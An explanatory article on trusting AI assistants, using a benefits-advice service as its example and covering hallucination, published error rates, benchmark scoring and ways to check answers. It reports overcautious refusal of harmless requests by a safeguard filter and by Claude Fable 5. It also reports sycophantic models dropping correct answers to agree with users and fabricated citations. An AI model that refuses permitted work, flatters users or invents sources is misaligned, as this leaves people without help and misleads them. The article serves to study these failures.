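# Whether to trust an AI system's answers, and how its accuracy and safety can be checked

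## How an AI assistant produces an answer, and what it means to trust it

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a computer program that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. Each is built around a *model*, a large trained network that turns input text into output text. The developer adds instructions, search, filters and a screen to type into, and together with the model these make up the *AI system*. Much of what people read about accuracy concerns models rather than the systems they use, and the two can differ a good deal. Both will give some wrong answers, and these usually look just like the right ones. A false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact is commonly called a *hallucination*.

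Imagine an advice service with a dozen staff who help people claim welfare benefits. Clients ask whether they qualify, how much they will get, and how a new job or an inheritance would affect their payments. The rules are long and full of exceptions, and they can change every year. The manager would like her staff to ask an AI assistant these questions. A wrong answer could cost a client months of income or leave her with an overpayment to pay back, and the adviser might well not notice the mistake, because advisers would ask only when they didn't already know the answer. The supplier says the product is accurate and safe, but the manager has to decide whether to use it without being able to see how it was made.

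### From question to answer

Suppose a client on a means-tested benefit has just inherited some money, and their adviser asks how much the client can have in savings before the benefit stops.

The reply depends mostly on training, which happened months earlier. The developer collected a very large amount of text, removed some of it, and adjusted the model to predict the next short piece of text (a *token*), one at a time. That text may well include the official page on savings limits. It probably also includes old leaflets, forum posts and pages about other benefits in other countries, and the developer's filtering may have removed something useful. Training also has an end date. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, gives June 2026 as the date for Claude Fable 5.1, a model from the company Anthropic. If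 the government changed the limit in July, the model does not contain the new figure.

A model trained on clean and current text would still make some errors. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that if nothing in the training text lets a model separate true statements from false ones, it will sometimes produce false ones. Grammar is easier to learn because its patterns recur millions of times. But the savings limit for one benefit in one year is an arbitrary number, and a sentence giving it as 6,000 reads as well as one giving it as 8,000. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) reports a stronger result, a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination across all possible inputs. The proof doesn't estimate how often models get ordinary questions wrong, so a model could still get savings limits right nearly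 every time.

Developers then train the model further by having people compare answers and favouring the kind they choose. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, so training can reward a plausible invention more than an admission of ignorance. *The System Hallucination Scale* points out that raters also prefer answers that agree with them. An adviser who writes "she's fine up to 10,000, isn't she?" is therefore asking a riskier question than one who leaves the figure out.

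Tests also reward guessing. Many *benchmarks*, the fixed sets of questions that developers use to score their systems, give one mark for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a one-in-five chance of being right earns a fifth of a mark on average by guessing and zero by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues think this grading is why hallucinations persist, and they would rather change how the main benchmarks are scored than add more hallucination tests.

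The model receives the adviser's question along with a *system prompt*, a set of instructions from the operator that users often never see. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the published instructions for one of its models, runs to many pages. On legal and financial questions, the model is to supply facts and avoid confident recommendations. If someone asks about a dose of over-the-counter medicine for a child, the model is to look up the product label, and if it cannot find the label, it is to give no number from memory. An advice service could write a similar rule for benefit rates into its own system prompt. Other instructions ask for brief replies, with short caveats and only a high-level summary unless the user wants more, so the adviser may get the correct limit without the exception that covers her client. Anthropic also sometimes appends reminders to the user's message,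 so the model may be working from text that neither the adviser nor her manager wrote. The published prompt is also incomplete. Willison found that Fable 5.1 described rules for ending a conversation that do not appear in it, and the model attributed them to further blocks of instructions, including some on search and citation.

If the system can search, it may fetch the current official page, which corrects many of the errors that come from training. But sometimes it doesn't search. When it does, it may find last year's page, or find the right page but copy the wrong figure because the page lists separate ones for couples and single people.

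The model then writes the reply token by token. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the system picks one. The choice usually involves some randomness, so the same question may get a different answer if asked again. Current models often write out intermediate reasoning before answering, which catches some mistakes but can introduce others.

The last component is the *safeguard filter*, a separate program that blocks or alters inputs or outputs while the system is in use. Some filters act before the model writes anything. A filter can remove a correct answer or cause a different model to answer. When users of Claude Fable 5 raise certain topics, Anthropic sends the query to Claude Opus 5 instead. The company says this happens in under 5% of sessions on average and admits that the filter catches some harmless requests. A question about savings should pass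 through unchanged, but someone who chose a model for its test scores may occasionally get an answer from a different one.

Nothing in this process ties how well an answer is written to whether it is true. A person who can write three clear paragraphs on benefit rules has usually spent time learning them, so fluency in people is some evidence of knowledge. A model learns to write from billions of sentences, but perhaps only a handful of them state the savings limit for a given benefit, so it can write equally well whether the figure it gives is right or wrong.

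Models can still carry some trace of their own uncertainty. *The System Hallucination Scale* cites work by Kadavath and colleagues, who found that larger models were reasonably well *calibrated* on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions: their confidence roughly matched how often they were right. But the adviser's question is neither kind, and the later training can keep that uncertainty out of the answer's wording.

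### Four questions in one

"Can I trust it?" runs together at least four questions:

1. Is this answer right?
2. How often is the system right on questions like mine?
3. Is it safe to use?
4. Is its maker honest about it?

For the advice service, each kind of trust needs different evidence. Checking the official page settles whether a particular answer is correct. Judging the assistant's general accuracy requires counting right and wrong answers over many benefits questions, and a high score on a medical exam is weak evidence of that. Safety depends on what happens after an error. A mediocre assistant may be safe if an adviser checks every reply, but even an excellent one may be unsafe if its rare mistakes lead to evictions. Trust in the maker is also separate from trust in the product, since an honest company can sell a poor product and be open about its faults.

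In a notorious 2016 study, which the philosopher Juan Durán examines in detail in *Beyond transparency* (2025), the computer scientists Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built a program that sorted identity photographs into criminals and non-criminals. They used over 1,850 photographs, about 1,120 of them of people with no convictions. The program scored 0.954 on a standard measure of how well a classifier separates two groups, which is the chance that it ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. Durán takes the score to mean that the program was right about 95% of the time, which is not strictly the same thing. When Wu and Zhang retrained the program on photographs with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, no better than chance. So the original program had picked up something in the pictures that went with the labels, but this test didn't show what it was.

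On the second question, the program did very well, at least on photographs like those, though Durán doubts that the figure would hold for a larger and more varied set. On the fourth, he knows of no evidence that anyone manipulated the results, and the random-label check could have discredited them. But there is no good reason to think the program is right about this particular man. Durán objects that the shape of a face gives no grounds for believing that its owner committed a crime, and that a high score can come from choosing the data and tuning the settings. A model can predict well and still be wrong, as Ptolemy's model of the planets was.

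Another reason is the proportion of people in the photographs who were wanted or convicted, which was about two in five. Suppose the proportion in the street is one in a hundred, and the program is right 95% of the time about each group. Then roughly five out of six people it flags are innocent. The program is also plainly unsafe to use, because a judge who sentenced people by the curve of a nose would violate their right to due process, as Durán and Pozzi (2025) remark in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*.

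### Asking the assistant

Asking the assistant whether it is reliable is not a dependable way to settle any of the four, though it is the easiest. The assistant produces its reply the same way it produced the answer about savings, from the same training and under the same instructions. If it makes confident errors about benefits, it can also make them about itself. Durán makes a parallel point about the face program, that justifying an output by the functions that produced it is circular. Asking "are you sure?" is not much better, because a model whose training inclines it to agree with users may abandon a correct answer.

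The company that makes an assistant also shapes its answers. Anthropic describes its products in the system prompt and includes a notice about events after the end of training that the model could not otherwise report. When Willison wanted summaries of changes to Claude's prompts, he used another company's model, partly for cost but mainly because he did not trust Claude to summarise instructions that might be influencing its output.

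An assistant's stated confidence can become useful once somebody has compared it with how often the assistant is right over many questions, but the reason to trust it is then that comparison.

### Reliance and assurance

*Reliance* means acting on an AI system's answer. Overreliance is acting on wrong answers, and underreliance is rejecting right ones. Both can occur in the same advice service. *Trustworthiness* means the qualities of a system and its maker that would justify relying on it, whether or not anyone does. People, like AI systems, can be trusted without being trustworthy. Durán and Pozzi give the example of Zholia Alemi, who practised as a psychiatrist for over 20 years with no medical qualification. Her patients very likely trusted her throughout.

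The manager wants *assurance*, meaning evidence and argument that justify confidence in a stated claim. The claim has to be specific enough to test, such as "It gives this year's savings limit correctly for at least 98 in 100 of the questions our clients bring", rather than "It's accurate".

Engineers split the work of finding out into *verification*, which checks that a system meets its written specification, and *validation*, which checks that it does the job people need done. Suppose the specification requires a link to an official page in every answer. If every answer has one, the assistant passes verification on that point. If clients still receive wrong advice because the pages do not cover their circumstances, it fails validation. (People also talk of verifying a single answer, by which they just mean checking it.)

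### Trust or mere reliance

Philosophers disagree about whether "trust" is the right word for a machine. The modern discussion goes back to Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), which distinguishes trusting someone, which means depending on their good will, from only relying on them. Kant's neighbours relied on his regular habits to set their clocks. If he had slept in one day, Baier says, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they were only relying on him. She writes that "We can still rely where we no longer trust", as when a shopper keeps buying from the local shop after a poisoning scare because she counts on the owner's fear of losing money. Many later writers took betrayal to be the mark of broken trust, but *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* points out that on Baier's more careful account, broken trust may amount only to being let down.

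Mark Ryan's *In AI We Trust* (2020) argues that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it. Ryan disagrees with a European Commission expert group that wanted people to be able to trust the technology itself. He grants that people can have confidence in an AI system, believe it competent and be vulnerable to its failures, but he argues that it has no good will towards them and cannot answer for what it does. He borrows the example of a sexist employer who treats women on his staff properly only because he fears the law. They can rely on him but would be unwise to trust him. In practice, Ryan worries that calling AI trustworthy lets the people who built it avoid blame.

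*Beyond the algorithm* describes one reply, from Simion and Kelp. They hold that being trustworthy means being disposed to meet one's obligations, and does not require good will. An AI system's obligations come from its function, which depends on what its designers meant it to do and what it has a history of doing well. On this view, a dependable benefits assistant could be trustworthy in the full sense.

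Durán mostly avoids the word "trust" and asks when someone is justified in believing an output. His answer, which he calls computational reliabilism, is that the output must come from a reliable algorithm, meaning one whose outputs are true most of the time. People can judge this without seeing inside the algorithm, by looking at technical testing, sound scientific practice, and the scrutiny of a wider community. His account explains what good reliance would need more than it rebuts Ryan.

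This approach has its own difficulties, which Durán and Pozzi acknowledge. A diagnostic system can count as reliable overall and still miss an individual patient's cancer. Outsiders also rarely have all the relevant signs, so they may give too much weight to the few they have. The second problem looks more serious for an advice service, which may have little evidence beyond the supplier's brochure and its own trials.

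The user does not have to decide which side is right. Ryan himself allows trust in the people and organisations behind a system, and on that kind of trust the philosopher Onora O'Neill is the better guide. *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency* (O'Neill and Bardrick, 2017), a briefing about companies in general, argues that "more trust" is a foolish aim. Bernie Madoff's investors trusted him, and he defrauded them of billions. People should instead try to place trust and mistrust well, by judging whether an institution is honest, competent and reliable in the matter at hand. The briefing adds that publishing information is not enough if its readers cannot understand or assess it. A system prompt many pages long is a fair example of such information.

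So the dispute affects where to look for evidence of competence (the system's record) and of honesty (the company's conduct), and also who is responsible for a mistake. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay damages to a customer after the airline's chatbot wrongly told him that he could claim a bereavement discount after he had travelled. The tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. An advice service would be in much the same position, because its clients trust the adviser and most will never know which program she consulted.

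## How often assistants are wrong, and how to read a published error rate

Published error rates for AI assistants vary widely. Public broadcasters found a serious problem in 45% of AI assistants' answers about the news. Researchers judged half of 250 chatbot answers on health to be problematic. Yet Microsoft reports that its AI system got 83% of some very hard medical cases right, while physicians got 36%. These results can all be correct, because the studies tested different systems on different questions and defined errors differently.

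Before using a published error rate, a reader needs to know which model it describes, when that model was tested, what the questions were, who graded the answers, what the graders counted as an error, and whether the model could decline to answer. The option to decline can reverse the ranking of two models.

### News answers

The 45% comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study that the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran with the BBC. In late May and early June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 questions, all of which audiences had actually asked. Journalists then graded 2,709 answers. The German broadcaster DW (2025), which took part, reports that the journalists did not know which assistant had produced each answer.

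The journalists marked each answer for accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and "editorialization", meaning loaded words that the source had not used. The 45% counts every answer with a significant problem in at least one of these areas. Significant sourcing problems were the most common, affecting 31% of answers, where the cited page did not support the claim or the assistant cited nothing usable. Significant accuracy problems, including misquotation, affected 20%. The 20% is therefore the better measure of how often assistants got the news wrong, though the sourcing figure matters more to someone who plans to check answers by following the links.

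The questions may have raised the sourcing figure because each one asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which few ordinary users would do. Gemini also raised the overall figure, which would have been about 34% without it. It had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly with sourcing, while the other three assistants ranged from 30% to 37%.

The results varied even more from question to question. Assistants had significant problems other than sourcing in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 football World Cup, 46% of answers to "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", and 47% of answers about how many people had died in the Myanmar earthquake, when the toll was still changing. A question about the savings limit for a benefit seems similar to the World Cup question, unless the government has just changed the limit. A question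 about how an inheritance affects a couple's payments is probably closer to the one on tariffs.

The graders had an interest in the outcome, because broadcasters lose readers to AI assistants and the EBU used the results to press for regulation. Blind grading protects the comparison between assistants, but it doesn't change how strict the graders are overall. A journalist may well call a missing perspective "significant" when a reader would not.

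The assistants refused to answer only 17 of the 3,113 questions, or 0.5%, counting the extra ones that individual broadcasters added. The BBC's first study, published in February 2025, had found a refusal rate of 3%. Between the two rounds, the share of answers in the BBC's own data with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37%, so figures like these go out of date within months. The EBU (2025) said in its press release that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. Anyone quoting the 45% should first look for a newer round and, if there is none, give the test date with the number.

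### Health answers under strain

In February 2025, Nicholas Tiller and colleagues put 50 health questions to each of five chatbots: ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek and Meta AI. Two experts rated the 250 answers. According to HealthDay's *Chatbots Do Not Perform Well for Misinformation-Prone Health Topics* (2026), they found 30% "somewhat" problematic and 19.6% "highly" problematic, for a total of 49.6%. The study appeared in *BMJ Open* in April 2026, when the answers were already 14 months old.

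BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* describes a problematic answer as one that could plausibly lead a lay person to an ineffective treatment or to harm if they followed it without professional guidance. An answer with no false statements could therefore still be problematic, for example if it gave a fringe theory as much space as the evidence. The researchers wrote their questions to push the chatbots towards bad advice, and chose topics where misinformation was already common, such as stem cells and athletic performance. They acknowledge that this may have overstated how common problematic answers are. Their approach is a reasonable way to find weaknesses, but the resulting rate does not measure the chance that the next health answer will be bad.

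The assistants also did much better on questions with one correct answer than on open-ended questions, which typically asked for a list. Open-ended questions produced 40 of the roughly 49 highly problematic answers.

Two reports of this study differ on what one of its figures measures. BMJ Group's press release says that 29 of Grok's 50 answers (58%) were *highly* problematic. ScienceAlert gives 58% as the share that were problematic at all, alongside 52% for ChatGPT and 50% for Meta AI. ScienceAlert's version is almost certainly right. If Grok alone had produced 29 highly problematic answers, the other four chatbots would have produced only about 20 between them, which is hard to reconcile with the finding that quality did not differ significantly between the five. A reader who relied on the press release would think Grok far more dangerous than it was.

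Other health studies have found lower rates. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2*, a study of answers about the skin condition rosacea, cites work by Draelos and colleagues, who examined answers to patients' requests for advice. They judged between 21.6% and 43.2% of the answers problematic, depending on the chatbot, and between 5% and 13% unsafe. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, which tested newer models on a single wrist injury, reports inaccurate or misleading statements in 8 of 44 answers and potentially harmful advice in none. All eight came from Copilot and Gemini 3.5 Flash. ChatGPT 5.5 and Perplexity had none, but each gave only 11 answers, too few to show that their true error rate is low.

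Health answers have probably improved, but the drop from 50% bad in the earlier study to 18% in the later one doesn't show by how much, because the questions and the definition of a bad answer changed along with the models.

### Against physicians

An error rate is easier to judge next to the error rate of whatever people would use instead. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes a study published in *Science* that compared Microsoft AI's MAI-DxO system with generalist physicians. Both worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests before settling on a diagnosis. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, while the physicians, who had reference materials, were right 36% of the time. On more typical emergency cases, the system was right 80% of the time and the physicians 47%.

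The system's 17% error rate is much lower than the physicians' 64%. But a generalist faced with a case from that journal would normally call a specialist, so the second comparison, on emergency cases, is more useful for most purposes. Microsoft was also testing its own product. In a simulated case, the answer to each question is available on request, while a real patient may forget a symptom or not think it worth mentioning.

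### How 95% became 34%

That last difference matters a great deal. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) measured the same models first alone and then when used by ordinary people.

Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about someone falling ill at home and revised them until all three agreed on the best course of action, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions each scenario might involve, and their combined lists became the answer key. The researchers then recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The fourth could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each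 participant worked through up to two scenarios, choosing a course of action and naming the conditions behind the choice. Each group gave 600 responses in total.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenario and asked the questions directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the best course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the best course of action in fewer than 44.2%. People without a chatbot did about as well at choosing the course of action, but their odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If chatbot users named one in about a third of cases, that means people without a chatbot did so in a little under half.

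About 60 percentage points were lost between the model and the person. To find out where, Bean and colleagues searched the conversations for relevant conditions. At least one came up in 65.7% of conversations with GPT-4o, 67.0% with Llama 3 and 73.2% with Command R+, or roughly 69% overall. About 26 points were therefore lost in the conversation itself, often because people left out details. In 16 of the 30 transcripts the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the information the model needed. In seven of those 16, the person mentioned more symptoms later.

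The larger loss, of at least 34 points, came after a relevant condition had already appeared on the screen. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants' final lists averaged 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. Participants would have done almost as well by picking from the chatbots' suggestions at random. They had no medical training, and the chatbots' wording did little to help them tell good suggestions from bad ones. One participant explained a choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

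The chatbots were also inconsistent. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar messages. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

The well-known 95% figure is generous. An answer counted as correct if any condition it named matched the doctors' list, with no penalty for wrong guesses, so the figure means only that a right answer appeared somewhere in the reply. Some of the gap may be due to the models listing more conditions. The drop for the course of action is smaller, from 56% to about 43%, but it arguably matters more, since a patient who goes to hospital in time can leave the diagnosis to the doctors there.

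The researchers also tried two easier ways of predicting how well people would do with the models. First, they scored the models on 236 questions of the kind used in medical licensing exams, on matching topics. In several cases a model scored above 80% where the people using it scored below 20%. Then they had GPT-4o play the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but they did well on different scenarios than real people did. A supplier that tests its product only on simulated clients learns little about how real clients will do with it.

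The trial ran from August to October 2024, on models that are now very old. Current models have more medical knowledge and may be better at asking for what the user left out, which would reduce the first loss. It is less clear whether they have reduced the second, and Bean and colleagues doubt that higher exam scores will carry over to real users. The 34% is a poor guide to any assistant on sale in late 2026. But if the manager were considering putting an assistant on the service's website for clients to use on their own, she should want to see a study with this design. Her advisers are better placed than the participants because they know which facts about a client matter, but they too would often be unable to tell which of two plausible answers was right.

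### Right, wrong and declined

In all the studies so far, the systems nearly always answered. When a model can decline to answer, a single percentage is not enough to describe its record.

The testing company Artificial Analysis publishes current scores for *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a test of factual recall in law, health, business and other fields. At the start of November, Claude Fable 5.1 had the most right answers, at 68%. Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, with 54 to Fable's 46. Fable must therefore have been wrong on about 22% of questions and have declined or only partly answered the other 10%.

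The company also reports a "hallucination rate", which it defines as wrong answers divided by all the questions the model did not get right. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 11%. Combined with the net score, this means the model got a little under 59% of questions right and a little under 5% wrong, and declined or partly answered the other 37%.

The contrast is even sharper between two older OpenAI models. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested them on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* version of their argument. The table gives the results for all four models in percentages. The last two columns are calculated by dividing figures in the first three.

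| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial | Wrong, out of those it answered | Wrong, out of those it did not get right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (Artificial Analysis) | 68 | 22 | 10 | 24 | 69 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Artificial Analysis) | 59 | 5 | 37 | 7 | 11 |
| GPT-5-mini (Kalai and colleagues) | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 | 57 | 25 |
| o4-mini (Kalai and colleagues) | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 | 79 | 97 |

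The two tests have different questions, so the top half of the table can't be compared with the bottom half. Both tests are also deliberately hard. When Artificial Analysis launched its test in November 2025, the best models had net scores barely above zero, and it has since removed questions that became too easy. The advice service's questions may well be easier, and an assistant that can look things up doesn't have to rely on memory.

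The model o4-mini has higher raw accuracy than GPT-5-mini, but it also gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. Fable's error rate is 22%, 24% or 69%, depending on the denominator.

Even people who write about AI for a living can misread a published error rate. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by total answers, then reports that Gemini 3 Pro Preview had 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate. Those figures can't both be shares of all answers, because they add up to 142%. The 88% applies only to the 46% of questions that the model did not get right, so the model was wrong on about 40% of all questions.

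A model can also get a low hallucination rate by saying very little. On the earlier version of the test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* shows the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B. This tiny model presumably didn't know most of the answers and declined nearly all of those questions. The rosacea study, *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2 for Rosacea-Related Information*, measured the share of each model's references that were invented. ChatGPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 always supplied references, and in places more than half were fabricated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no specific references for 70% of the questions, so it had fewer opportunities to fabricate them.

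Models sometimes refuse questions for reasons unrelated to their ability to answer them. When the testing company Vals AI tested Claude Fable 5, it let a substitute model answer whatever Fable refused. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the system scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Counting every question Fable refused as a failure lowered the score to 55.56% and the system's rank from second to 94th. Across all of Vals AI's tests, the same change lowered its score by about a fifth of a point. The higher GPQA score describes what a customer gets with the substitute model switched on, while the lower one is closer to what a chemistry teacher would get without it.

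### What a wrong answer should cost

The choice between a model that guesses and one that declines to answer depends on how bad a wrong answer is. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of marking tests rewards guessing. Of ten influential benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know", and the tenth gave only a little. They propose building the severity of a wrong answer into the test by stating a confidence threshold, *t*, in each question and setting the marks to match. A right answer would earn one point, declining would earn nothing, and a wrong answer would lose *t*/(1 − *t*) points.

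This penalty makes it worth answering only when the model's chance of being right is above *t*. Call that chance *p*. Answering earns, on average,

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

and declining earns zero. Multiplying the expression by (1 − *t*), which is positive, leaves *p* − *t*. So answering pays if *p* is greater than *t* and loses points if it is smaller. Setting *t* at zero gives the usual marking, under which guessing always pays.

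Suppose *t* is 0.75. The penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A model that is 80% sure gains by answering, because 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2. At 70% it should decline, because 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2. At exactly 75% the two come out equal. (The 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues gives this penalty as 2, which is a slip. The *Nature* version has 3.)

The researchers also tested how scoring affects the case for a simple remedy for hallucination, in which the model answers each question twice and declines if the two answers disagree. With Gemini 3 Pro, this cut wrong answers from about 28% to 9%, but it also cut right answers from 71% to 61%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. With a penalty of one point for a wrong answer, the remedy raised the score from 0.43 to 0.52. When the researchers told four leading models that they would lose 3 or 9 points for a wrong answer,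 all four, without the remedy, still gave so many wrong answers that they scored below zero, which is the score for declining every question.

The proposal has limits, which Kalai and colleagues mostly concede. Real users rarely say how sure they want the assistant to be. The scheme doesn't allow for an answer such as "probably 6,000, but check", which may be the most useful one an adviser could give. The right penalty also depends on the use, because a wrong load limit for a lift can do much more harm than a wrong date in a pub quiz.

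A buyer can make use of that dependence, though, by setting her own penalty for wrong answers and applying it to the published counts. If a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one carries no penalty, Fable 5.1 beats Gemini 4 Carbon by 68 to 59. With a 1-point penalty, Gemini leads by 54 to 46, and with a 3-point penalty, it leads by about 45 to 2. The order changes when the penalty is a little over half a point, and in benefits advice it should surely be higher than that. The calculation is rough, since nobody told the models about these penalties and they might have answered more cautiously if told. It also sets no penalty for a declined question, even though an adviser then has to spend ten minutes finding the answer some other way.

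### Finding a figure that fits

The manager probably won't find a study of this year's benefit rules, so she will have to use the closest one available. The broadcasters' results suggest that she should look for similar questions before looking for the same product. The error rate varied by almost 40 points between questions, but by only seven between ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity. A score on detailed rules with exceptions, such as tax or immigration rules, would be more useful to her than a score for the exact product on general knowledge. Next, she should look for a study whose users resemble the people who will be asking the questions. A figure for a model tested on its own is closer to what an experienced adviser will get than to what a worried client will get at home.

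She should also ask the supplier for counts instead of a percentage. "95% accurate" might mean that the assistant answered 100 questions and got 95 right, or that it declined 60 and got 38 of the other 40 right. In the second case it gives two wrong answers instead of five, but her advisers would have to look up 60 answers themselves.

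## How to check a single answer

An assistant that is right 95 times in 100 gives no sign of which five answers are wrong. An adviser can check an answer before acting on it, but checking takes time, and if she looked everything up she would have no use for the assistant. So she first has to decide which answers are worth checking.

### When a check pays

A check is worth making when

*p* × *L* × *d* > *c*

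Here *p* is the chance that the answer is wrong, *L* is the loss if she acts on a wrong answer, *d* is the chance that the check catches the error, and *c* is the cost of the check. The left-hand side is the average loss the check prevents.

Suppose the answer has a 5% chance of being wrong, and a mistake would cost the client $2,000. A check that takes $20 of the adviser's time would catch the mistake 80% of the time. The check prevents an average loss of $80 (0.05 × 0.8 × $2,000), which is four times its cost, so she should check. If a mistake would cost only $10, the same check prevents an average loss of 40 cents, and she should act on the answer without checking. The check breaks even when a mistake would cost $500.

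She will rarely know *p* exactly, but often she doesn't need to. With $2,000 at stake, this check is worth its cost whenever *p* is above 1.25%, so she can decide to do it without knowing whether *p* is 3% or 8%.

She can also use the rule to decide when to stop checking. Out of 100 answers like this one, five are wrong and the check catches four. One of the 96 that pass is wrong, so an answer that has passed has about a 1% chance of being wrong. A second check just as good would then prevent a loss of about $17 on average, which is less than it costs.

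The formula leaves out false alarms, in which a check leads her to throw away a right answer. The extra work they cause should be counted in *c*. False alarms matter most for the weaker checks.

Carefully rereading an answer is easy but catches very few errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 737 questions that needed a written answer. AI graders scored each of the 11,055 answers on how directly it addressed the question and how well it matched an expert's answer. The correlation between the two scores was 0.08, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. An answer that seems to address the question directly is therefore hardly more likely to be right than one that doesn't.

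### Run it or work it out again

The best way to check an answer is to work it out another way, because the result then doesn't depend on how persuasive the answer was. If the assistant says that a client will lose $34 a week, the adviser can enter the client's details into the government's own benefits calculator. If the assistant has written a spreadsheet formula, she can try the formula on a past case whose result she already knows. At the extreme, mathematicians have programs that check every step of a proof.

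Redoing a calculation checks only the part the user works out afresh. If the assistant used last year's savings limit and the user copies that limit into her own sum, the two results will agree and both will be wrong. She also needs a source for the figures that go into the calculation.

### Trace each citation

There are four things to find out about a citation, in this order:

1. Does the source exist?
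2. Does it say what the answer says it does?
3. Does that support the claim?
4. Does the source deserve belief?

Checking only whether a cited source exists would have caught about 3 in every 100 bad citations in the Colombian study. Manrique and colleagues had an AI grader sort 5,140 citations of specific laws and rulings. Only 53.2% were correct, while 45.2% named a real source that did not support the claim and 1.6% named one that does not exist. A legal team checked a sample and agreed with the grader 91% of the time on whether an answer contained a bad citation. The share of correct citations ranged from 90% for GPT-5.4 to 23% for Nemotron 49B, a smaller model from Nvidia.

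Those models were answering from memory. An assistant that can search should do better, but 31% of answers in the European broadcasters' study still had significant sourcing problems.

The third question is the easiest to skip, because by then the reader has opened the page and seen the right words on it. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) collects questions that chatbots tend to get wrong, including in what year a country first recognised internet access as a basic human right. Chatbots sometimes say 2000, because Estonia gave internet access a legal basis that year, but Estonia did not call it a basic human right. The paper's answer is 2009, when France did. A page on benefits can mislead in the same way if it gives the savings limit for couples and the client is single.

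The fourth question matters because even a well-known source can be out of date or wrong. Yazan and colleagues found that Wikipedia's list of the most biodiverse countries ranked Venezuela above Colombia for plant species, but more recent statistics put Colombia ahead. To check a benefit rate, the adviser needs the official page and the date from which the rate applies.

People often skip to this last question and answer it from the source's name alone. *AI Versus Accuracy?* (2026), a Columbia Journalism Review article, describes interviews with 20 people who get news from AI. They scanned the citations for outlets such as CNN, often without opening the links, and some said they could trust the AI because they trusted CNN. But CNN's reputation is no reason to trust an answer that misreports the CNN page. People may rarely use the links in an answer. In an experiment that Yazan and colleagues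 ran with their questions, only 1% of the ordinary web pages that people opened were ones the chatbot had linked to.

Tracing the citations for an answer's claims can easily miss information the answer leaves out. If the savings limit has an exception for inherited money, the assistant may quote the limit correctly and link to the right page but still mislead the client by omitting the exception. The adviser should also read the paragraphs around the quoted figure.

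### Ask again in fresh wording

If the adviser has no source to hand, she can ask the question again. She should start a new conversation, so that the old answer can't influence the new one, and leave out any figure she hopes to confirm. It also helps to ask a different question whose answer must be consistent with the first one. For example, if the assistant said that the benefit stops at 8,000, she can ask whether a client with 9,000 in the bank still qualifies.

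If the answers conflict, at least one is wrong, and she should go to the official page. Agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than she might think. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs in which members of a graduate computing course asked GPT-4.1 the same hard science questions, 50 times each. In 77% of the runs, at least 40 of the 50 replies gave the same answer, and in 48% of those runs that answer was wrong. For 28% of the questions, everyone who ran them got a confident wrong answer, so asking more times would not have helped.

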